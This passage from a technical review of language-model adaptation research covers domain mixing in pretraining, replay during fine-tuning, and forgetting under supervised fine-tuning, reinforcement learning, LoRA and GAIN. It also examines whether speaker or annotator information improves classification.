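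The gaps between the small and larger models were small to begin with. Dividing each reduction in loss by the share of the gap it closed gives the larger model an advantage of roughly 2.5% on music, 1.1% on proofs and 3.5% on chemistry. The small model won on proofs largely because tripling the number of weights made so little difference there. Still, the lower losses came with some gains in accuracy, of up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics questions and up to 4 points on music theory with a 2% mix.

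### Why mixing reduces overfitting

A model with a billion weights can memorise much of a 300-million-token dataset. The models fine-tuned on domain text alone kept getting better at predicting their training text, but after about five passes they began to get worse at predicting held-out text from the same domain.

Mixed pretraining allowed many more repetitions before this happened. The team attributes this to the general text acting as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages memorisation. Domain text makes up only a few percent of each batch, so a weight change that helps the model reproduce one tune but worsens its other predictions is unlikely to last.

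Early mixing also shortens the fine-tuning that follows. The model starts with a lower loss on the domain and needs less adjustment, so fine-tuning can stop before the model overfits. In the music experiment, the model with a 5% mix had gone through the domain set 33 times before fine-tuning. It still overfitted less during fine-tuning than the standard model, which was training on the set for the first time. The model with the 5% mix also forgot less of its general knowledge.

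### When an early start is worth it

Early mixing is most useful when the general text contains little that resembles the domain. The DatologyAI team trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied how much Japanese text their pretraining included. Some models started training on translated sentence pairs during pretraining, and others only in fine-tuning. Introducing the pairs early reduced loss by about 2% when the general text was 10% Japanese, and by about 5% when it was 0.1% Japanese.

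Similarity is harder to measure in advance. The team tried five measures, including the overlap in word frequencies and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell domain text from general text. All five predicted the gains well in the Japanese experiment. Across music, proofs and chemistry, however, they gave different answers about which domain was closest to general text, and the classifier's ranking was almost backwards. Ren and colleagues had a similar problem with their classifier-based distance between Chinese platforms. The standard model's loss after fine-tuning did rank the music, proof and chemistry domains correctly, but with only three domains that could be luck.

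The benefit of early mixing also depends on the size of the domain set. With 300 million tokens of music, the benefit kept growing as pretraining continued. With 3 million or 30 million, it shrank and could become a loss, because the model saw the same text too many times. For the 30-million-token set, it was better to pretrain on general text for 180 billion tokens and mix in 1% music for the last 20 billion, which took the model through the music about seven times. A 0.1% mix from the beginning would give the same number of repetitions, so less repetition does not fully explain the advantage of starting later. With the 3-million-token set, the model overfitted even with the late start.

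The best share of domain text also depends on the length of pretraining. For music, a 10% share was best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, but the model began to overfit with that share somewhere between 50 and 70 billion. Shares of 2% to 5% did better in long runs.

The team found a formula that describes this pattern. It treats the loss on held-out text as the loss on the training text plus a gap caused by overfitting:

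test loss = A·T^(−a) + C + G·T^g

Here T is again the number of pretraining tokens. The first part falls towards C as training continues, while the last part grows. The values of a, C, G and g depend on the share of domain text. With made-up values of 1 for A and C, 0.5 for a and g, and 0.05 for G, and with T in billions, the test loss is 1.56 at 5 billion tokens, falls to a minimum of 1.45 at 20 billion, and rises back to 1.56 at 80 billion. If a larger share of domain text doubled G, the minimum would come at 10 billion tokens.

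Earlier formulas for repeated data predicted that the loss would level off, so they could not describe a loss that rises again. The team fitted the new formula to mixes with 0% to 5% music and closely predicted the curve for a 10% mix. A second formula, for the improvement from fine-tuning, helped them predict that the 2% mix would overtake the 5% mix at around 280 billion tokens. But the main formula has twelve adjustable constants, and the team fitted it to each domain separately, so a developer would still have to run several small trials before using it.

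Early mixing requires paying for pretraining, but the team argues that the cost can be worthwhile because a smaller model is cheaper to run. It estimates that pretraining a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one after about a trillion tokens of use, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

Even that estimate is probably too favourable. The 3-billion-parameter model in the experiments had trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, put typical pretraining runs at around 10 trillion. A 3-billion-parameter model that a company can download is therefore likely to be much stronger than the one in the comparison, and a specialised 1-billion-parameter model may not match it.

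### Replaying general text during fine-tuning

Developers usually replay general text during fine-tuning to stop a model from forgetting what it knew. Kotha and Liang found that replay can also make the model better at the target task, even though it makes the fine-tuning data less like the target.

The experiments used models with 150 million weights, pretrained on general web text from C4 and fine-tuned on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or computer code. Training totaled 4 billion tokens. When general text was added to fine-tuning, a method called replay, pretraining was shortened by the same amount, so the improvement did not come from extra training. The version without replay was a strong baseline because its learning rate and number of passes were also tuned.

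To reach the same loss, a model without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. In a related set-up with larger models, of 300 million, 600 million and 1.9 billion weights, the benefit did not disappear with size.

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations for why replay helps. One is that the sudden change of data when fine-tuning begins makes the loss jump, and replay softens the change and gives the model more steps to recover. The other is that replay reduces overfitting, as general text seems to do in specialised pretraining. They illustrate the overfitting with a 400-weight linear model. After pretraining, its weights are close to the right ones for the target. If it is then trained on fewer than 400 noisy target examples, it can fit the noise exactly and predict worse than a random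 guess. Adding pretraining examples keeps the weights from moving so far.

In the linear model, a direct penalty on large adjustments works even better than replay. The closest equivalent for a language model is weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training. Weight decay made little difference in the language-model experiments, so the linear model is at best a partial explanation.

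Replay also helped two models with 8 billion weights. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to navigate websites, using recorded human demonstrations. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and adding general instruction-following examples improved it by up to 4.5%. Adding these examples helped more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. Tuning weight decay instead improved accuracy by less than 2%. They scored the model against recorded sessions, so these figures don't measure how often it would complete a task on a live website.

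In the other 8-billion-weight test, Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 on 200 million tokens of Basque. The language makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Replaying general text improved the model's accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%, even though the original pretraining data was not public and they had to use a similar open collection.

Replay and early mixing partly substitute for each other. In another experiment, Kotha and Liang moved some of the target data into the main part of pretraining. Once 75% of the code data had been moved, replay at the end no longer helped. Replay alone was as good as the best combination of the two for code, but the best schedules for instructions and mathematics also included some target data early on.

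The DatologyAI team found a larger advantage for early mixing on music. This may be because tunes in text notation are probably rarer than instructions in general web text. A standard model with 10% replay in fine-tuning did much worse than a specialised one with no replay, and it still did worse with 20% replay.

### Adapting a model without pretraining it

Pretraining usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate falls towards zero, and fine-tuning then has to raise it again. Kotha and Liang avoided this by putting the target data into the final phase of pretraining. Standard fine-tuning would need 2.8 times as much target data to match the result for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. These gains were larger than those from replay. For developers who cannot pretrain a model themselves, they recommend starting from a version saved before the learning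 rate fell, and they ask model developers to release such versions. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) takes this approach, starting its training on climate text from an earlier saved version of ModernBERT.

If only the finished model is available, the easiest method to try is replay, which mixes general text into the domain text. For the same amount of target data, a mix that is one quarter general text requires a third more training steps, and a mix that is half general text requires twice as many. Kotha and Liang found that a wide range of shares helped on Basque, so a few trials should be enough to find a good one. If the domain has a lot of varied text, collecting the part that most resembles the task is also worthwhile, as Gururangan and colleagues did with medical abstracts.

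The developer should first check whether the general model already performs well enough with a carefully chosen prompt, by comparing it with the adapted version on the kind of text people will use. Further pretraining may help little or not at all when the model is large and the field is well documented, as medicine is. It is more likely to help with a small model, a rare language or an unusual notation. Even then, the result depends on the training data and settings. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical models, cites earlier work in which further pretraining made a model worse at predicting text from the domain it was training on.

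Further pretraining is a poor fit for individual users. The 3-million-token music set, which was too small even for a late start, is about two million words, more than most people have ever written in emails and reviews. Unlabelled text also cannot directly teach the model that a person gives three stars where others would give four, however much of it that person supplies.

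## What does a model forget when it is adapted?

Adapted models usually get some questions wrong that they used to get right, even if their average scores barely change. Forgetting is typically modest after training on a new domain, but it can be severe if the training data is narrow or the learning rate is too high. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. LoRA often causes less than full fine-tuning, partly because the model learns less.

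### What an average score hides

The standard measure of forgetting comes from experiments in which a model learns several tasks in turn. Let a(i, j) be the model's accuracy on task i after it has trained on task j. With N tasks, *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the measure, called backward transfer, as

backward transfer = Σ [a(i, N) − a(i, i)] / (N − 1)

where the sum covers every task except the last. If accuracy on the first of two tasks is 80% just after the model learns it and 74% after the model learns the second, backward transfer is −6 points.

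This measure misses any losses that gains elsewhere cancel out. If a model loses ten answers out of a hundred and gains ten others, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. When the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 was turned into a chat model, it lost 8.0% of the answers and gained 8.9%, so its average accuracy rose by only about a point.

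Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so some answers change between right and wrong by chance. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With k options and accuracy a, the share of questions a model gets right by guessing is (1 − a)/(k − 1), which is 6.7% for a model that scores 80% on four-option questions. They multiply that share by the error rate after training and subtract the result from the measured forgetting.

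The correction for guessing is probably too small. Suppose a model scores 80% both before and after training, knows the same answers both times, and guesses afresh on the other questions. Luck alone would turn 5% of its answers from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 1.3%. In practice, models seem to guess more consistently than this. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model which further training apparently barely changed, showed only 1.3 points of forgetting after the correction. Weaker models guess more often, so their figures probably contain more noise.

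### Forgetting after training on a domain

Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models with the versions they started from. The table shows how further pretraining on code affected the general abilities of Qwen2.5 models. All figures are corrected for guessing, and the last column is calculated from the two earlier columns on old answers.

| Model size | Right before | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Share of old answers lost |
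|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 50.9% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 13% |
| 7 billion | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 74.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 9% |

Harmon and colleagues call this low to moderate forgetting and conclude that larger models forget slightly less. The number of lost answers does not fall steadily with size, but larger models started with more correct answers and lost a smaller share of them. A 7-billion-weight model trained on mathematics forgot more, losing the answers to 12.9% of all questions.

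Some of these models may still have the knowledge but not give it in a usable form. The code models sometimes answered an ordinary question and then continued with program code, which made the answer hard to extract. They also appeared to forget much more when prompted in a chat format than when the prompt included worked examples. So a developer who sees a drop in performance should try a different prompt before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

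Training on narrow data caused the most forgetting. OpenMath2, a mathematics model built from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 without chat training, lost 28.8% of all questions, meaning that it got them wrong after the original model had answered them correctly. The most it could have lost was 54.5%. OpenThinker2, which trained on a broader mix, lost 2.9%, although it was four times as large and started from a chat model. Merging a trained model with its original version, which Doll and colleagues used to restore instruction following, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

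### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model has written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, even when both methods reach the same performance on the new task.

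Comparisons of forgetting need to match models on new-task performance, because a model that has barely trained will have forgotten little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, varying settings such as the learning rate. At each level of performance on the new task, they compared the versions that had kept the most general ability, measured on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, general ability stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a substantial loss of general ability.

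Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measure the change with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the base model, meaning the model before this training, gives answer y with probability p(y), and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability q(y), then

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer equally often.

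Suppose a question has two equally good answers, "4 pm" and "16:00", and the base model gives the first 80% of the time. A supervised dataset happens to use "16:00" in 80% of its examples, and the model learns to do the same. The KL divergence is then

0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) = 1.11 − 0.28 = 0.83

using natural logarithms. If the model had shifted only to 60% and 40%, the figure would be 0.09. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers equally, so it gives the model no reason to change, and the divergence stays near zero. All these models are right every time, but supervised fine-tuning has changed one of them a lot for no benefit.

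Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. Its new task was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so a picture of a 4 could correctly receive a 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in the internal features for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

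A further experiment suggests that the training answers affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues built a supervised dataset with labels as close as possible to the base network's own predictions. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all lost about the same amount of general ability for a given gain from supervised fine-tuning on science questions. Harmon and colleagues found a small effect of model size, but the two results are compatible because they did not compare models that had learned the same amount.

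### How well does KL divergence predict forgetting?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions, general knowledge questions or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on other tasks. A 70-billion-weight Llama model generated the answers for supervised training. The other tasks included two safety datasets, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

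The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two larger models.

| Model and training task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
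| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The gap is large, though some of the supervised losses may again be due to format. On a test of open conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to exactly zero after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win occasionally, so this one had probably stopped replying conversationally.

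Chen and colleagues measured KL divergence for two smaller models and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting (an R² of only 0.27). A weak linear correlation is not surprising, because the figure pools tasks whose divergences range from below 1 on knowledge questions to over 1,000 on arithmetic. But the link was also weak within tasks. Reinforcement learning always had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the higher divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six comparisons.

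Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own current outputs. Removing two other features of their reinforcement-learning method, a penalty on KL divergence and a way of scaling rewards, made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Fine-tuning on correct answers collected from the model once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote a new set of answers before each pass through the data. This is a practical compromise because generating answers once per pass takes less computation than generating them at every step.

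Shenfeld and colleagues also think that training a model on its own outputs keeps it close to its starting point, but the two accounts disagree about whether KL divergence is a reliable measure of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) adds to the doubts. In its experiments, higher divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each correlation is based on six data points. KL divergence is probably useful for spotting a training run that has changed the model far too much, but a poor substitute for testing the abilities a developer wants to keep.

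The theory is also not decisive. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models an adapted system as a mixture of old and new behaviour. It proves that supervised training on new data alone ends with no weight on the old behaviour, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps some. But the reinforcement learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the result depends on the targets as well as the training method, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out about a similar comparison.

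Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it can be slow. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), it preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model took longer to learn the new task.

Adaptation can also cause forgetting within the task the model is being trained on. In one experiment in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved on a single try from 23.7% to 34.4%. But the share it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 77.3% to 68.8%. The model had become more reliable on some problems and lost the ability to solve others.

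### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

Models fine-tuned with LoRA often forget less than fully fine-tuned ones, but a low forgetting score can also mean that the model learned little. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training BERT on several language tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA, yet final accuracy across the tasks was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%). The forgetting score here is backward transfer, which compares the final score on each task with the score just after learning it, so a model that never learned a task well has little accuracy to lose.

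Larger models show the same trade-off in some domains but not in others. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) further pretrained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on medical text or on mathematics. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and the target domains with medical questions in Chinese and school mathematics problems.

| Version | Medical training: general knowledge | Medical training: target test | Maths training: general knowledge | Maths training: target test |
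|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.3% | 35.6% | 65.3% | 36.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.6% | 49.7% |
| LoRA | 64.3% | 48.2% | 64.9% | 48.8% |

After medical training, LoRA preserved almost all of the model's general knowledge but produced only half as much improvement on the target test as full fine-tuning. In mathematics, it produced nearly as much improvement as full fine-tuning, with far less forgetting. One possible reason for the difference is that the medical test requires many new facts in Chinese, while the mathematics test relies more on skills the model already had.

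Zhang and colleagues got better results than either method by copying the layers that mattered least for general text and training only the copies. The resulting model scored 65.2% on general knowledge and 61.8% on the medical test, but the copied layers made it larger.

The choice of learning rate can reverse the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) revisits a 2024 finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA learns less and forgets less. The earlier work compared the two methods at the learning rate best for learning the new task. Lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too. Across a range of rates, and with the same optimiser used in pretraining, some version of full fine-tuning always learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

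A model adapted with LoRA can also forget badly, even though its original weights are frozen, if the adapter changes its outputs too much. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), standard LoRA training left a 14-billion-weight model performing worse than a 1.5-billion-weight one, and forgetting seemed to increase with size. Combining replay of general text with a small penalty on KL divergence removed nearly all of the forgetting and only slightly reduced the new learning.

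### Scaling existing features

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, propose a more restricted change than LoRA. Where LoRA adds a new matrix BA to a weight matrix W, their method, GAIN, multiplies W by a diagonal matrix S:

W becomes SW or WS

Each number on the diagonal of S scales one existing feature or output. All start at 1, so training begins from the original model. In the simplest version, the trained values for GPT-2 Large stayed between 0.94 and 1.06. As with LoRA, a developer can merge the change into the weights after training.

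Yao and colleagues trained each model on eight domains in turn, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia, financial text and books, using about 200,000 tokens from each. They measured perplexity on the seven earlier domains. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. The table compares the final models with the original ones. The version of GAIN used here scales features in two places in each layer.

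| Model | GAIN, earlier domains | LoRA, earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million weights | 12.9% better | 17.9% worse |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.0% better | 28.0% worse |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.6% better | 36.1% worse |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 8.8% better | 24.0% worse |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.1% better | 19.5% worse |

"Better" here means better than before any of the training, so it mostly reflects what the model learned from those domains and kept. With the simplest version of GAIN on GPT-2 Large, the average improvement on the seven domains was 11.1% just after training on each one and 10.5% at the end, so by the standard measure the model forgot only slightly. With LoRA, the average improvement was larger at first, at 21.4%, but by the end the model was worse on average than before any of the training.

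The most convincing comparison is between runs in which the two methods learned about the same amount. With a lower learning rate and five times as many training steps, LoRA improved GPT-2 Large by 17.6% on each new domain, about the same as the 17.9% for the fuller version of GAIN. But LoRA still made the model 7.2% worse on the earlier domains than the original model, while GAIN made it 12.9% better.

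The gaps for the larger models are less reliable because Yao and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size, and that rate was probably too high for LoRA on some of them. Immediately after training on books, the LoRA version of Mistral was 11.2% worse at predicting books than the original model. This was a failure to learn rather than forgetting, and a lower learning rate might have prevented much of the later damage.

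Yao and colleagues argue that LoRA forgets because BA can push a layer's output in directions that W could not produce, whereas scaling cannot. But if W is square and has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, its output can already point in any direction and BA adds no new ones, which weakens their proof. Their measurements are more informative. After training on all the domains, the ten strongest directions in the weights overlapped with the original ones by 0.91 for GAIN and 0.53 for LoRA, where 1 means no change. GAIN may forget less simply because it changes the model's main features less.

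The restriction also means that GAIN can reweight features a model already has but cannot create new ones. Yao and colleagues expect it to fall short on domains very unlike the pretraining data, such as a language with a different vocabulary. When they adapted the English-trained GPT-2 Large to German Wikipedia, GAIN improved the model by 7.4%, about 3 points less than LoRA did. Nearly all their other tests used English text, and the longest sequence had 24 rounds of training.

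A model forgets earlier domains mainly when the same weights are trained on each domain in turn. A developer can instead train a separate LoRA adapter for each domain. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, although the model may do worse on general questions while the adapter is in use.

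## When does a model need to know who is speaking?

A model needs to know who is speaking when the best guess for the same text differs from one person to another. Even then, information about the speaker has to show how a new person differs from everyone else. In tests on people outside the training data, it has brought small gains. The one large gain, from 49% to 90% accuracy, almost certainly comes from tests on people whose labels were in the training data.

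### Three levels of knowledge

Zhu and colleagues compare three classifiers, each the best possible one given what it has to work with. The first has only the text, X. The second also has M, some partial information about the domain, such as a reader's age or a sample of their writing. The third has the domain D itself, which for a single reader means knowing how likely that person is to give each label to each text. Their error rates are

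R_pool = E[1 − max P(Y | X)]

R_DI = E[1 − max P(Y | X, M)]

R_full = E[1 − max P(Y | X, D)]

In each formula, "max" is the probability of the most likely label, so the formula gives the average chance that the best guess is wrong. "Pool" refers to pooling everyone's data, and "DI" stands for domain-informed. Extra information can't make the best possible classifier worse, so R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full.

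The main theorem gives a minimum for the first of these gaps under posterior drift:

R_pool − R_DI ≥ γε/2

The symbol γ measures how predictable people are. The theorem requires that, for every text and every M, the probability of the most likely label exceeds that of the second most likely by at least γ. The symbol ε measures how much people differ. If we pick a text at random and draw M twice, independently, from the people who might be reading it, the informed classifier must give different answers for the two draws with probability at least ε.

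### A worked example

Suppose a site has two equally common types of reader, who label texts as positive or negative. The types have the same usual label for 60% of texts and opposite ones for the other 40%. Every reader gives their type's usual label 80% of the time.

A model that isn't given the reader's type is right 80% of the time on the shared texts, which make up 60% of the total, and 50% of the time on the disputed ones, which make up the other 40%. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%. A model that is given the reader's type is right 80% of the time on both kinds of text, so its overall accuracy is 12 points higher.

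In the theorem, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two random readers belong to different types half the time, and the types differ on 40% of texts, so ε is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The guaranteed gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.06, or 6 points, which is half the actual gain.

The last step of the proof loses the missing half of the gain. The proof first shows that wherever the blind and informed classifiers disagree, the blind one loses at least γ in accuracy. In the example, they disagree for half the readers on 40% of texts, or 20% of cases, so the loss is exactly 0.6 × 20% = 12 points. Zhu and colleagues then bring in ε by using the fact that this disagreement is at least half as frequent as disagreement between two random readers. In the example the two are equally frequent, so halving accounts for only half the actual gain.

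The bound is much tighter when one type is rare. If the second type makes up only 5% of readers, the theorem guarantees a gain of 1.14 points and the real gain is 1.2. This gain is small on average, but nearly all of it goes to the rare type. The blind model gives the majority's answer on disputed texts, so it is 56% accurate for the rare type. Knowing the type raises that to 80%.

Even partial information about the reader can improve accuracy. In the earlier example with two equally common types, if the model has only a hint, such as the reader's age group, that points to the right type 75% of the time, its best guess on disputed texts is right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 74%, halfway between that of a model that knows nothing about the reader and one that knows the reader's type.

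### When the theorem promises nothing

Posterior drift does not always change the best guess. If one reader calls a text positive 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, "positive" is the best guess for both. Knowing which reader is judging the text would improve the model's predicted probabilities but not its accuracy.

The condition on γ is also strict, because a single text that some reader is equally likely to label either way makes γ zero. A more general theorem in the same paper avoids this by averaging the margin over the cases where the blind and informed classifiers disagree. Both theorems are about ideal classifiers, so a real model with limited data may gain less than they guarantee, or nothing.

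When one classifier is best for every domain, as in most cases of covariate shift, an ideal classifier gains nothing from being told the domain. Zhu and colleagues tested this on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the correct label for a dog is the same in every style. They trained linear classifiers on frozen image features, with and without a short description of the style. The description raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small version of the image model DINOv2, and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large version. These results are consistent with the theory, because extra information can make up for a classifier that is too simple, and the benefit should shrink as the features improve.

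Zhu and colleagues argue that plain training on pooled data has been hard to beat because most benchmarks for domain generalisation consist of images, where there is little posterior drift to exploit.

### Twenty reviews by the same person

The 20 extra reviews that raised accuracy slightly on Amazon gave only partial information about a person. Zhu and colleagues chose them at random and left out their star ratings. Average accuracy on new reviewers rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy at the 10th percentile rose by about the same amount.

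These gains are close to the noise. The baseline's average has an uncertainty of 1.1 points over three runs, and the gain at the 10th percentile is a single review. But the effect is probably real, because it also appeared with frozen features. Adding an average of the reviewer's other texts raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points every time, across two feature extractors and two kinds of classifier.

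Several things could limit the gain, and its size does not show which. A person's writing may contain little information about how they use stars, reviewers may rarely differ enough to change the best guess, or the model may have made poor use of the reviews. Zhu and colleagues do not report a run with 20 reviews by someone else, which would have shown whether the gain came from knowing the author or just from having more text.

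### Annotator profiles and the 90% result

The other text experiment used sentences that paid annotators had rated from very negative to very positive. For each rating, Zhu and colleagues gave BERT the sentence and a profile of the annotator that included age, race, region, income, education, politics and gender. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5%.

Zhu and colleagues count 1,481 annotators in the training data and 878 in the test data, but they don't say in the main text or the appendix whether the two groups overlap. They compare their results with those of an earlier paper, *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used the same dataset with training and test sets of the same size. Deng, Zhang and colleagues state that the same annotators appear in both sets, and they count 1,481 annotators in total, so the test set has no new annotators.

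So the 90.5% almost certainly describes people the model had trained on, with about 40 labels each. It is not evidence that a profile would work for someone new. A profile with a dozen details can identify a person, so the model may have learned each person's habits rather than anything about age or politics.

Results with frozen features fit this suspicion. Adding the profile to a linear classifier raised accuracy by less than a point, while adding it to a small neural network raised accuracy by 23 or 30 points, depending on the features. For a given profile, the linear classifier can only add a fixed amount to each rating's score, which is enough to capture general strictness. The network can also respond to combinations of details. We would expect its larger gain if it recognised individuals, but the same gain could also occur if, say, older people reacted differently to particular sentences.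 Only a test on new annotators would distinguish these explanations.

Deng and colleagues did run such a test, though with a different kind of information. They trained a vector for each annotator and another for each label, and represented a person's labelling habits by averaging the vectors of the labels they had given. With BERT, both kinds of vector together raised accuracy on the sentiment data from 47.1% to 64.6% for annotators seen in training. When they put different annotators in the training and test sets, accuracy was 43.9% from the text alone and between 37.0% and 40.8% with the vectors. On four other datasets, covering hate speech, emotion, humour and inference, the vectors helped with annotators seen in training, but with new ones they made no difference or lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

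This is unsurprising, since a vector learned from a person's labels contains nothing useful about someone who has not labelled anything. A demographic profile is available for a new person, so it might work better, but neither paper tests one on new annotators.

A simple baseline shows how much annotators' individual habits matter in this dataset. Deng and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the sentence and always predicts the annotator's most common rating. It was right 49.5% of the time, slightly more often than BERT was when given only the sentence.

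### Human language modelling

Instead of adding information about people during fine-tuning, a developer can build it into pretraining. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, point out that ordinary pretraining treats two posts by the same person as if they were as unrelated as posts by strangers. Their alternative is to predict each word from the words before it and from a summary of what the author wrote earlier:

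P(next word | earlier words in this text, U)

Here U is the user state, a vector that changes as the person writes more. The word "sick" is probably praise from someone who posts about skateboarding, but probably not from someone who posts about hospital visits.

Their model, HaRT, is a modified GPT-2 with 12 layers. It puts a person's posts in order of time and splits them into blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block, it updates the user state:

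U_new = tanh(W_U U_old + W_H H)

H is the output of the eleventh layer for that block, W_U and W_H are learned matrices, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The new state therefore mixes the old one with what the person has just written. In the next block, HaRT adds the state to the input of the second layer's attention mechanism, where it affects how much weight the model gives to earlier words when processing each word.

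HaRT's design doesn't depend on a user's identity, so it needs no new parameters for a new person. The user state starts as an average computed from the posts of more than 500 training users, and HaRT updates it as it reads the new person's text.

Soni and colleagues trained HaRT on Facebook and Twitter posts by 96,000 people, from a collection of about 100,000, and tested it on 2,000 others. On the new people's posts, HaRT had a perplexity of 26.1, 46% lower than the 48.5 of an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same collection. HaRT's advantage was only slightly larger for people whose other posts it had trained on.

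This comparison favors HaRT because GPT-2 was trained on one message at a time, while a HaRT block holds many. HaRT can therefore use a person's recent posts even without any user state, so some of the improvement may simply come from the extra text.

The classification results help to separate the causes. The table gives F1 scores for classifying tweets by sentiment and by the author's stance on a topic such as abortion or climate change.

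| Version | Stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on the same posts | 68.6 | 76.8 |
| HaRT trained without the user state | 68.7 | 77.0 |
| HaRT, with no earlier posts by the author | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| HaRT, with earlier posts where available | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Most of HaRT's advantage remains when it has no information about the author. Pretraining with a user state seems to produce a somewhat better model of single tweets, and the author's history adds only 0.3 points on stance and about half a point on sentiment. But these datasets are a weak test of how much history helps, because at least half of the authors in each have only one tweet.

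### Group traits or individual history?

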